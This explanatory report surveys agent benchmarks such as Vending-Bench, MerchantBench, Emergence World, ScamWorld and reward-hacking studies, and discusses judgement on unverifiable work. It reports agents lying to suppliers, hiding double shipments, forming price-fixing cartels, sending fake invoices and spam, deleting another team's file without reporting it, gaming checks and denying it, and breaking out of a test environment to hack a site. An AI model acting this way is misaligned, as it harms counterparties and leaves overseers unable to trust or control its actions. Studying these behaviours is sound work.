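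Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these percentages are not error rates for everyday questions. People working with pen and paper, who had one try at each question rather than sixteen, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, so the best models were more accurate than a typical person. In a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on pictures and worst on logic and arithmetic, and the models did the reverse.

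About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow pointed. More reasoning helped little with these. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort improved its consistency by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic questions, but by only 3 on visual ones. An agent that works from screenshots relies on the same kind of perception at every step. When the same information is available as text through the page's code or a programming interface, reading that text is probably a better safeguard than increasing the model's reasoning effort.

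## Trials in which agents run a business for months

Researchers also test whether an agent can pursue a goal for months by giving it a business to run. Most of the tests described so far end when the agent finishes a task, but a shop always needs restocking, and an early mistake leaves less money for later. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a continuing task. Because the task has no set end, researchers score what the agent has accumulated. Most of these trials simulate the business, so an agent can get through a year of trading far faster than a person could. They therefore test thousands of connected decisions, but not operation over a year of real time.

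### The first Vending-Bench

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. They founded Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents by having them run businesses. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate the machine. It looked for wholesalers, ordered stock by email and set prices, while a sub-agent filled the machine and collected the cash. Another language model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

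These jobs are all easy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844 after five hours. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and every model failed in some runs.

The collapses usually began when the agent misjudged a delivery. A supplier's email gave an expected arrival date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods were already there, although they might come later in the day. It told the sub-agent to fill the machine, and the sub-agent reported an error. A person would have checked again later. In Sonnet's shortest run, of about 18 simulated days, the agent announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported a financial crime to the FBI. After a similar mix-up, Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily legal threats, with deadlines that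 shrank from 30 days to one second.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents failed because their memory was full. Each model could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any notes it looked up. Across nine models, they found almost no relation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped (a correlation of 0.167, where 1 is perfect).

That figure depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 on average, long before its memory filled on day 111. Without that model, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.81. Even a correlation that high wouldn't show that a full memory causes collapse, because an agent that sends few messages per simulated day will take more days both to fill its memory and to stop selling. Two other results are better evidence against the memory explanation. Sonnet kept selling for an average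 of 51 days after its memory filled, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

### A simulated year with dishonest suppliers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a full year, again with $500 to start. Suppliers may now quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods after agreeing to a deal. Deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business and customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the bank balance at year's end, normally averaged over five runs.

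The table combines the September 2026 leaderboard with Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which gave those three models six runs each.

| Model | Average final balance | Share of estimated good play ($63,000) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 15% |
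| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% |

Epoch AI reports that the $63,000 is Andon Labs' own estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn in the year. It isn't an average from people who took the test, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The estimate implies a profit of about $171 a day, while GPT-6 Astra made about $41. The balances also leave out model usage fees, which were $810 for the year with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees cuts Astra's lead over Sol from about $1,090 to about $380.

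According to Andon Labs, the top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse, and to buy at good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. The leading models seem to have overcome the collapses of early 2025, and commercial skill is probably what separates them now. But a steady rate of tool use shows only that an agent keeps working, not that its decisions are good.

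A newer model can also do worse. In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had ranked only 12th. It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It also suspected throughout the simulated year that it was taking a test, and recalled from the published paper that every product had a preset price elasticity. When a supplier went bankrupt, it treated the event as a trap. This was partly correct, since the designers had put failing suppliers into the simulation. But an agent that thinks its customers are fake may behave differently than it would in a real shop.

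Fan and colleagues, who built a rival test, object that language models play the suppliers in Vending-Bench 2. The suppliers' replies therefore vary from run to run, and an agent may be able to talk them into deals no real wholesaler would accept. Fan and colleagues also list the test as closed-source, which would prevent outsiders from checking the scores by rerunning it.

### An online shop with 98,843 products

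Agents did much worse than people in *MerchantBench*, which Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) published in July. The agent runs an online shop for 365 simulated days and chooses what to sell from 98,843 real product records from the Chinese wholesale site 1688. It starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, can list 50 products at a time and can act every 12 simulated hours.

The shop holds no stock. When a customer places an order, the shop immediately buys the item from a supplier, but it isn't paid until some time after delivery. Product faults show up later still, as refunds and bad reviews. These lower the shop's overall rating, which reduces sales of everything else it lists.

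Eight models each ran the shop three times in each of two harnesses, 48 runs in total. One harness was minimal, while the other, called Hermes, added planning, memory and the ability to run code. Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes did best, finishing with an average of 59,460 yuan. Three people with no e-commerce experience averaged 217,610 yuan, so the best agent earned 27.3% as much. Shi and colleagues also wrote a simple program that dropped products after a week without sales and picked new ones from a daily market report. It made 24,480 yuan, beating six of the 16 combinations of model and harness.

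Some agents ran the shop less actively as the year went on. Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes used 62% of its chances to act early in the year but only 37% by the end. On day 282 of one run, it wrongly recalled that the year would end on day 285, and it stopped filling empty slots until that date had passed. Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 of one run that its shop was beyond saving, then did nothing at 355 of its remaining 523 chances. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed busier but cut its range from 47 products to three because it wrongly believed that removing weak products would send more customers to the others.

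These failures look like the incoherence that the leading agents in Vending-Bench 2 have overcome, but the two tests' scores conflict less than that suggests. Both tests included GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 24% of the human average in MerchantBench and 15% of the estimated good result in Vending-Bench 2. GLM-5.2 earned 19% and 13%. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the human average comes from three beginners and the good result is an estimate by the test's designers, but neither test shows agents performing close to the level of a good human player.

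MerchantBench didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, which top the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent that has found good suppliers for its one vending machine can repeat much the same routine for months, but in MerchantBench, an agent that stops looking for new products falls behind, because demand for products such as electric fans and hot-water bags rises and falls over the year and old listings lose visibility.

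An online shop also has more room to grow than a single machine. The human participants took 9,442 orders on average, nearly five times as many as Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, although they made less profit on each. As their cash increased, the human participants moved into more expensive products, while several of the models kept buying in about the same price range. Small differences in judgement early in the year can compound when a shop reinvests its profits.

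The harness also mattered, with average final assets 53.3% higher in Hermes than in the minimal harness. Most of the clearest cases of agents becoming less active came from models other than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the minimal harness, GPT-5.6 Sol acted more than 99% of the times it could, even in its least active 30 days, but it still earned less than a fifth of what people did. Inactivity therefore can't explain the whole gap between agents and people.

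The human average comes from three people with one run each, so the 27.3% could change considerably with a larger group. Many of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.

### Real shops and real money

Andon Labs has also had agents run real shops. In the first phase of Project Vend, a 2025 collaboration with Anthropic, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs staff did the physical work. The shop lost money. By Anthropic's account, the agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts and told some to pay into an account that didn't exist.

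Andon Labs reported in *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that the agents it was then operating could use tools and handle smaller tasks, but planned badly over long periods and often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. One agent offered customers credits at its happy-hour price, which Andon Labs described as effectively a loan on terrible terms. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

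In Project Vend's second phase, the companies used newer models and gave the agent better records. They also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and added a second agent as its manager. Anthropic reported better results and found the required checks more useful than the manager, which was also too lenient with customers. As with the spending limit and the sub-agents described earlier, a fixed procedure worked better than relying on the agent's judgement.

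By 2026, Andon Labs was running a market and a café. Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, reports that the agents Andon Labs has tested in physical retail include Luna and Mona. It says Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales (roughly $4,000 to $5,000) but lost money on an event that the agent justified as useful publicity. Sales figures without rent, wages and stock costs can't show whether a shop is viable, and people still have to carry boxes and serve coffee. Nearly everything known about these shops comes from their operators. Their admissions of failure are probably the most reliable part, since a company that builds autonomous businesses has little reason to exaggerate how badly they do.

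The latest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, removed human help altogether. Three models each started five real online businesses, as Faisal (2026) describes in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Each business opened on 30 November with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email and a browser. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and a product that customers couldn't get simply by asking a chatbot.

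| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 AI-run businesses lost money. Together they took $698 from 12 sales, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data.

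This is weak evidence about whether agents can run companies, because most human founders would also make a loss in their first three days and nobody ran a comparison group. Still, the ranking shows a problem with judging an agent by profit over a short period. Claude ranked below an agent that sold nothing, even though it found paying customers for four of its five businesses and may have learned something it could use in a second week.

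### What happens when agents live among other agents

A shop's agent may increasingly deal with other companies' agents, and its behaviour may depend on theirs. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied this in five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents, over 15 days. The towns started out identical except for the models. The agents could talk, trade, vote on new rules and move around more than 40 places, and they had to maintain their energy to stay alive. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the software didn't prevent them.

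| Models in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | Moderate |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | Rose rapidly | Little |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | None |
| All four models | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | The most, with frequent disagreement |

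The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules, so a short test might have rated them as well behaved. But they died, which happens in this world only if agents run out of energy or the others vote to remove them. Nobody voted, so they must have run out of energy. Like the idle merchants in MerchantBench, they failed by not doing what they needed to do, a failure that is easy to miss in the first few hours.

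The mixed town, where agents ran on different models, is the most relevant to the open internet. Akkil and colleagues found that agents there behaved differently from agents running on the same model in a single-model town. A firm that tests its agent alone may therefore learn little about how it will act among strangers' agents. The towns had already diverged within the first week, but it took longer to see that crime would level off in the mixed town and keep rising in the Gemini town.

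Akkil and colleagues work for the company that makes the platform. Their detailed results come from one run per town, although they say repeated runs ended similarly. Most of the models were small and cheap, and all were several generations old by the end of 2026. The results are stronger evidence that an agent's companions affect its behavior than that any one company's models are peaceful or violent.

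### Coherent agents can trade badly or dishonestly

An agent can pursue profit all year and still be bad at making it. Fan and colleagues tested 18 models in *E-Commerce Bench*, where agents run up to four online stores for a simulated year and deal with suppliers whose prices and concessions follow fixed rules. GPT-5.6 Sol turned 100,000 yuan into about 1.43 million, more than any other model, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but earned a middling profit.

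Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier and found that 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting the price down as the year went on. A human buyer would normally start the next negotiation from an earlier discount. The agents could store past prices in their notes, so this looks more like a failure to use past prices than to remember them.

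To judge honesty, Andon Labs reads the agents' reasoning, notes and emails, and counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or deliberately made up a figure. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't been charged for. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and still earned the most, so dishonesty wasn't necessary for a high score.

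Competition led to other misconduct. In Vending-Bench Arena, agents run rival machines in the same location and can email each other. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing cartel in all six of its games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and always rejected it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it.

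Agents may have done some of this because they were in an obvious game, but they have also harmed real people. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models each had $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, so it sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. The seven agents earned nothing, and most chose to sleep for much of the time. Bottleneck Labs' account is the only evidence for most of these details. The instruction was unusually crude, because a business owner would normally set some limits.

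Notes help an agent follow the same policy from month to month, whether or not the policy is honest, so better memory can make dishonesty more persistent. In Vending-Bench 2, Grok 4.7 sometimes received the same shipment twice, and it wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide this from suppliers. An owner who looked only at the bank balance would see a good year. To find out how the agent had made the money, the owner would have to read its emails and notes.

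## Work that has no checkable answer

Researchers could score the shopkeeping agents by their bank balances. Most office work has no such number, but Newman's second demand was that agents be able to do it anyway, for example when asked to draft the next marketing campaign. In their survey of long-running agents, Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state plus a checkable criterion for completion, so by their definition the marketing request isn't yet a task.

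### Four difficulties in one request

People call work "unverifiable" for several different reasons, and all of them can apply to the marketing campaign.

The request may be ambiguous. A sales director who asks for "the next campaign" might mean one for the product due in spring or one for the product that is selling badly now. The director knows which, so the agent can find out by asking one question.

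Quality may be a matter of judgement. Two experienced marketers could disagree about which of two drafts is better, even if both drafts have the right product, budget and dates. The director can give an opinion, but customers may not share it.

The outcome may not be known until much later. Everyone might agree that a marketing campaign should win customers who keep coming back, but the company won't know for a year whether it did. By then, a competitor's price rise or a warm summer will have affected sales too.

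The goal itself may need to change. While reading old sales records, the agent may discover that customers leave because deliveries are late. A successful campaign would then bring in more customers, and late deliveries would disappoint them too. A good employee would tell the director this before writing any slogans.

A tax case in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test with 50 simulated work environments, shows how a correct answer can still be inadequate. Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax, she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly concluded that both dates qualify, but it didn't mention that she would lose the exclusion if the sale was delayed past about the end of August 2027. A program that compared only the conclusions would mark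 this answer as right, even though a good tax adviser would have told Anna about the deadline.

### Why training favours work that a program can mark

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each of a model's many attempts at a task so that it can make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the task is to fix a bug in a program, the score can come from running the program's tests, which often takes seconds, and a developer can repeat this for thousands of bugs. A marketing campaign, by contrast, produces one result, months later. Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in code and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

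Developers have several ways to score other work, and an agent can exploit each of them by producing something that only looks good.

People who assign this kind of work can write down the criteria for judging it. A marketing manager might require that a draft name its audience, keep to the budget and follow the brand guidelines. This splits a vague judgement into smaller questions that different reviewers will answer more consistently. But an agent can meet the first criterion by naming young parents as the audience and then write a campaign that could be for anybody. Written criteria also leave out whatever their author didn't think of, such as a deadline.

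A language model can apply the criteria cheaply. Xu and colleagues contrast SWE-bench, which is graded by running software tests, with PresentBench, where a model judges presentations against a checklist. *DesignTaste* (2026), a test of visual design, cites 2023 research by Zheng and colleagues on the biases of such graders. A model's judgement can depend on the order and length of the two answers it compares, and it may favour its own writing. An agent trained against a grader with these biases may learn to write longer answers without improving them.

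People can instead compare two drafts and choose one. Nobody can do this millions of times, so developers commonly train a second model to predict the choices. It gives each draft a score *r*, and the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers draft A to draft B is

*P*(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

A one-point lead therefore means a 73% chance of being chosen. The score reflects what reviewers chose, whatever their reasons. If hurried reviewers pick the more polished of two drafts 73% of the time, even when its market figures are invented, that draft will score a full point higher and the agent will learn to produce polished drafts.

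Developers can also score the intermediate steps of a long task. The marketing agent might earn credit for finding the brand guidelines and checking the budget, but it might also earn credit for opening ten reports when two would do. Chen and colleagues warn that the measures researchers use to train and evaluate agents may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If so, the evaluation would miss the faults that training introduced.

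When outcomes take a long time to appear, developers can train models on old records whose outcomes are already known. A marketing company, for example, could use its past campaigns. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* describes a model trained on 700,000 matched pairs of papers to judge which research would have more impact, measured by citations. The model did better than GPT-5.2. But citations are a doubtful measure of good research. *TastyBench*, which tests whether models can predict how quickly papers gather citations, acknowledges this. A model that learns from citations may learn to spot fashionable topics instead.

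### When the check is weaker than the goal

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. This can happen in ordinary work as well as in training. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several software teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done. A check that measured only free space would have passed the agent's work.

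The example comes from tests by the security startup Gray Swan, which ran models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives results for 20 models, including these:

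| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences are too large to be mostly noise, at least between the top and bottom of the table. Google makes both Gemini models, so a developer can apparently reduce cheating a great deal from one model to another. Even at a rate of 4.1%, an unsupervised agent doing five such jobs a day would cheat about once a week. The rate in everyday work is probably lower, because Gray Swan was looking for cheating and presumably chose scenarios with an easy shortcut.

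Other testers got less reassuring results. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. According to *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment that same month and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

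Having a second agent review the work may help less than a firm would expect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of those that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A firm should therefore probably remove rejected work from shared records, as well as marking it as rejected.

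Researchers could count the cheating in these experiments because they knew what it would look like. Efroni plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one, because human inspection and model graders can both be unreliable. A real marketing plan has no planted shortcuts for a program to detect. If the agent writing the plan invents three customer interviews to support it, the director will find out only by asking for the recordings.

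### Passing the tests and doing the job

Even software has qualities that tests don't measure. METR's finding that agents do worse when people judge the whole of their work comes from an August 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of the solutions METR reviewed was good enough to use without changes. Those that passed needed another 26 minutes of work on average to fix missing documentation, thin testing or untidy code. The model is old and the sample small, so the 38% is a poor guide to how current agents perform, but the gap between passing tests and being usable is a more lasting result.

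METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found a similar contrast between kinds of task. Agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a job that would take people weeks, but they were significantly weaker on open-ended challenges that required strategic judgement or a model of what an adversary would do.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

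Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The two statements are compatible if a design can be nearly good enough without anyone wanting to use it. These ratings show progress, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. METR's staff are also the intended users of these designs, so they are well qualified to judge them, but another organisation might not have agreed.

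### Choosing between research proposals

An agent needs to recognise good work to know when a draft is finished, which is a different skill from designing it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Baig and colleagues first had to find proposals on which people agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion and 68% for revised judgements that they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals with scores at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs and raised the estimate to 77%.

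The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance. Almost every model scored within two standard deviations of chance, so guessing could plausibly explain its result. The filtering had removed the closest calls, so the models were failing on cases that people found relatively clear.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking means little. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those are part of the 92, it must have chosen correctly on only about 4 of the remaining 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. This may be because models concentrate too much on how well a proposal answers its question,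 and Baig and colleagues found some evidence for that. A proposal can answer its question well and still be a poor use of six months. This resembles the fourth difficulty, in which the agent should question the request.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 reasoned only briefly and couldn't search the web. More time might well help both. The human figure is also approximate because it uses a randomly chosen researcher's score for each proposal. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, so the true gap may be wider than 17 points.

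### Whole pieces of professional work

Agents do much better in some tests of professional work. For GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, experienced professionals from 44 occupations supplied 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. On 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human work in 47.6% of comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4.

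The Remote Labor Index, released by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety in October 2025, tested agents on 240 complete freelance projects, including animations, architectural designs and games. Judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

Both tests rely on human judges, so that can't explain the difference. The freelance projects were longer, taking people nearly 29 hours on average compared with about seven for GDPval, and many needed video or three-dimensional models. GDPval's tasks also came with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the model had one attempt with no conversation. People still had to judge quality, but the tasks weren't ambiguous and their goals didn't change. A firm whose requests are as complete as GDPval's can expect better results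 than one whose director writes a single-line request.

Presentation may matter too. OpenAI noted that Claude Opus 4.1, which came first, stood out for the look of its documents and slides, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Clients care about layout, so this isn't necessarily a fault in the test, but we would expect the same result if reviewers noticed formatting more easily than errors. Newer models have since replaced all the ones scored here.

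*“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in Harvey's test of realistic legal work in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Todd also cites a *New York Times* quiz in which readers preferred AI-generated passages to those of famous novelists more than half the time. Books that are more than a quarter AI-generated made up about 20% of titles in 2026 and about 10% of revenue, so people evidently buy them, but they earned less than half as much per title as other books.

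### Do agents ask when a request is unclear?

Ambiguity is the only difficulty that an agent can remove immediately by asking, provided it notices the ambiguity and someone answers. Evidence on whether agents notice is mixed. Claude Code asks for clarification more often on complex tasks, as it should, but Claude Opus 4.7 earned only about half the available credit on the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that require asking a simulated user questions.

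Agents may also have little reason to ask questions. A grader who sees only the finished draft gives no credit for a good question, and an agent that stopped to ask one in a one-attempt test like GDPval would have nothing to submit. If developers grade agents this way during training, the agents will learn to guess confidently.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported online. A language model labelled 43% of the reports as overeagerness and 6% as reward hacking. These are unverified complaints, and people are more likely to post about an agent that rewrote their files than about one that asked a pointless question, so the collection can't show which of those two mistakes is more common.

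Unnecessary questions waste people's time. An agent should ask a question when the chance that its guess is wrong, multiplied by the time a wrong guess would waste, exceeds the time the question takes to answer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the director means the other product, and a draft for the wrong one would waste three hours. The expected loss is 36 minutes, so a question that takes the director five minutes is worth asking. If the agent is unsure which of two logos to use, with the same 20% chance of being wrong, and swapping them takes five minutes, the expected loss is only one minute. The agent should then pick one and mention its choice. Twenty questions like that would take the director 100 minutes, which might be longer than writing a clearer brief would have taken.

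An agent can lose more time waiting for an answer than a person would spend giving it. If it asks a question at six in the evening and stops until nine the next morning, it loses 15 hours. It can avoid much of this delay by asking everything it can foresee at the start, or by continuing with parts of the job that don't depend on the answer. It can also state its assumption and carry on, as long as the work is easy to redo. That wouldn't be acceptable for a payment, where the question is a request for approval.

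The calculation requires an accurate estimate of how likely the agent is to be wrong. A model that is 95% confident in a guess that is right only half the time will skip questions it should ask, even if its rule for when to ask is sensible. Sometimes there is also no sign that information is missing. Anna's request was clear, and a clarifying question would have brought up the deadline only if the agent had already thought of it.

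### Will judgement follow?

Todd argues that people mistake AI being worse at a task for AI failing to improve at it. On this view, AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to verify, and the skills models learn on checkable tasks carry over to it. Todd's clearest example is LMCA, a set of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety from the nonprofit Redwood Research. Models score the arguments, and researchers compare their scores with those of experts. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. METR found that models trail people at a similar exercise, and this trend suggests that the gap is more likely to be temporary than permanent.

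*TASTE* provides some evidence against this view. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general tests of agents, so they should have done well on it if judgement simply followed from general ability, but they scored near chance. The test is too small to rule out slow improvement, and Todd allows that research taste may be improving more slowly than the average skill.

*TasteVal* (2026) also measures research taste, and Todd sees progress on it speeding up around the start of 2026. According to Todd, a model in *TasteVal* designs experiments to improve some outcome, and a model that designs them better reaches the same performance with less computing power. Researchers can therefore measure the result of its judgement soon afterwards, whereas *TASTE* relies only on the opinions of experienced people. The contrast suggests that models' judgement improves fastest where someone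 has found a way to check it.

Slow feedback is the main reason to expect a lasting delay. In three months, a developer could complete about 130,000 consecutive rounds of trial and correction if each test runs in one minute, but only one if the test is a campaign that takes three months to show results. Todd replies that verifiability is a matter of degree and that the standard methods still work, only more slowly. A developer can also observe thousands of companies' campaigns at once, which gives each round far more data, but it still has to wait three months for the next round and can't rerun the same quarter with a different slogan. Better graders could shorten the wait by predicting the outcome, but their predictions need checking against real results, especially once agents have learned what the graders score highly.

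Todd thinks developers may find learning methods that need far fewer examples, perhaps within a year. That would considerably weaken the argument from slow feedback. Without such a discovery, agents will probably improve soonest at work like tax returns and contracts, where professionals have already corrected many similar cases. A company deciding whether to fix its deliveries before it advertises has only one case, and may never learn what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

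## Fraudulent websites and manipulative page design

An agent can keep to its goal and choose a suitable product but still send its user's money to a fraudster. Suppose the agent organising the dinner for forty needs a projector. A fake shop could take the payment and send nothing. In an advance-fee fraud, the seller would offer a free projector, then demand a customs charge, then an insurance charge. A genuine shop might show a countdown that restarts whenever the page loads, or add a warranty to the basket without asking. False urgency and preselected extras are dark patterns, page designs that steer visitors into choices they did not intend.

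Fraudulent websites and manipulative page designs deceive through the content of an offer or the layout of a page, and most of their makers intend them for people. Text that gives the agent secret instructions is a different problem. Newman asked only that agents resist trickery well enough for people to keep adopting them, so it matters how often agents are fooled and how much they lose.

### Six models on 363 scam sites

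Scam sites are hard to study because they soon disappear, and an agent that fell for a live one would pay a real criminal. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore rebuilt 363 reported scam sites on their own computers for *ScamWorld*. They recovered the original pages from the web or from archives and added whatever was missing, such as a checkout. The sites cover 38 fraud mechanisms and 26 languages. The researchers also built 53 legitimate sites in the same way, to test whether an agent that avoids scams will still buy from legitimate sites.

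Each task is an ordinary request, such as buying a course or booking a rental, and the agent starts on the site. To complete the task, it must take one final action, usually making a payment or entering private information. Many real scams show no sign of fraud until the goods fail to arrive, so every rebuilt site shows a sign before the final action. About half of the original sites already contained at least part of this sign, and the researchers added it to the rest. They counted a scam as successful if the agent took the final action, whatever it wrote about the site.

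In a separate test, they asked the same models to look around each site and judge whether it was a scam.

| Model | Fell for scams during tasks | Completed legitimate tasks | Recognised scams when asked | Called legitimate sites scams when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 100% | 99% | 8% |
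| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 96% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 100% | 98% | 6% |

Most of these models are smaller and cheaper, so the table provides little evidence of how the best agents on the market perform. Luna's lead also slightly overstates how well it resists scams. In 10% of its attempts on scam sites, it neither took the final action nor warned the user, mostly because of its own limitations.

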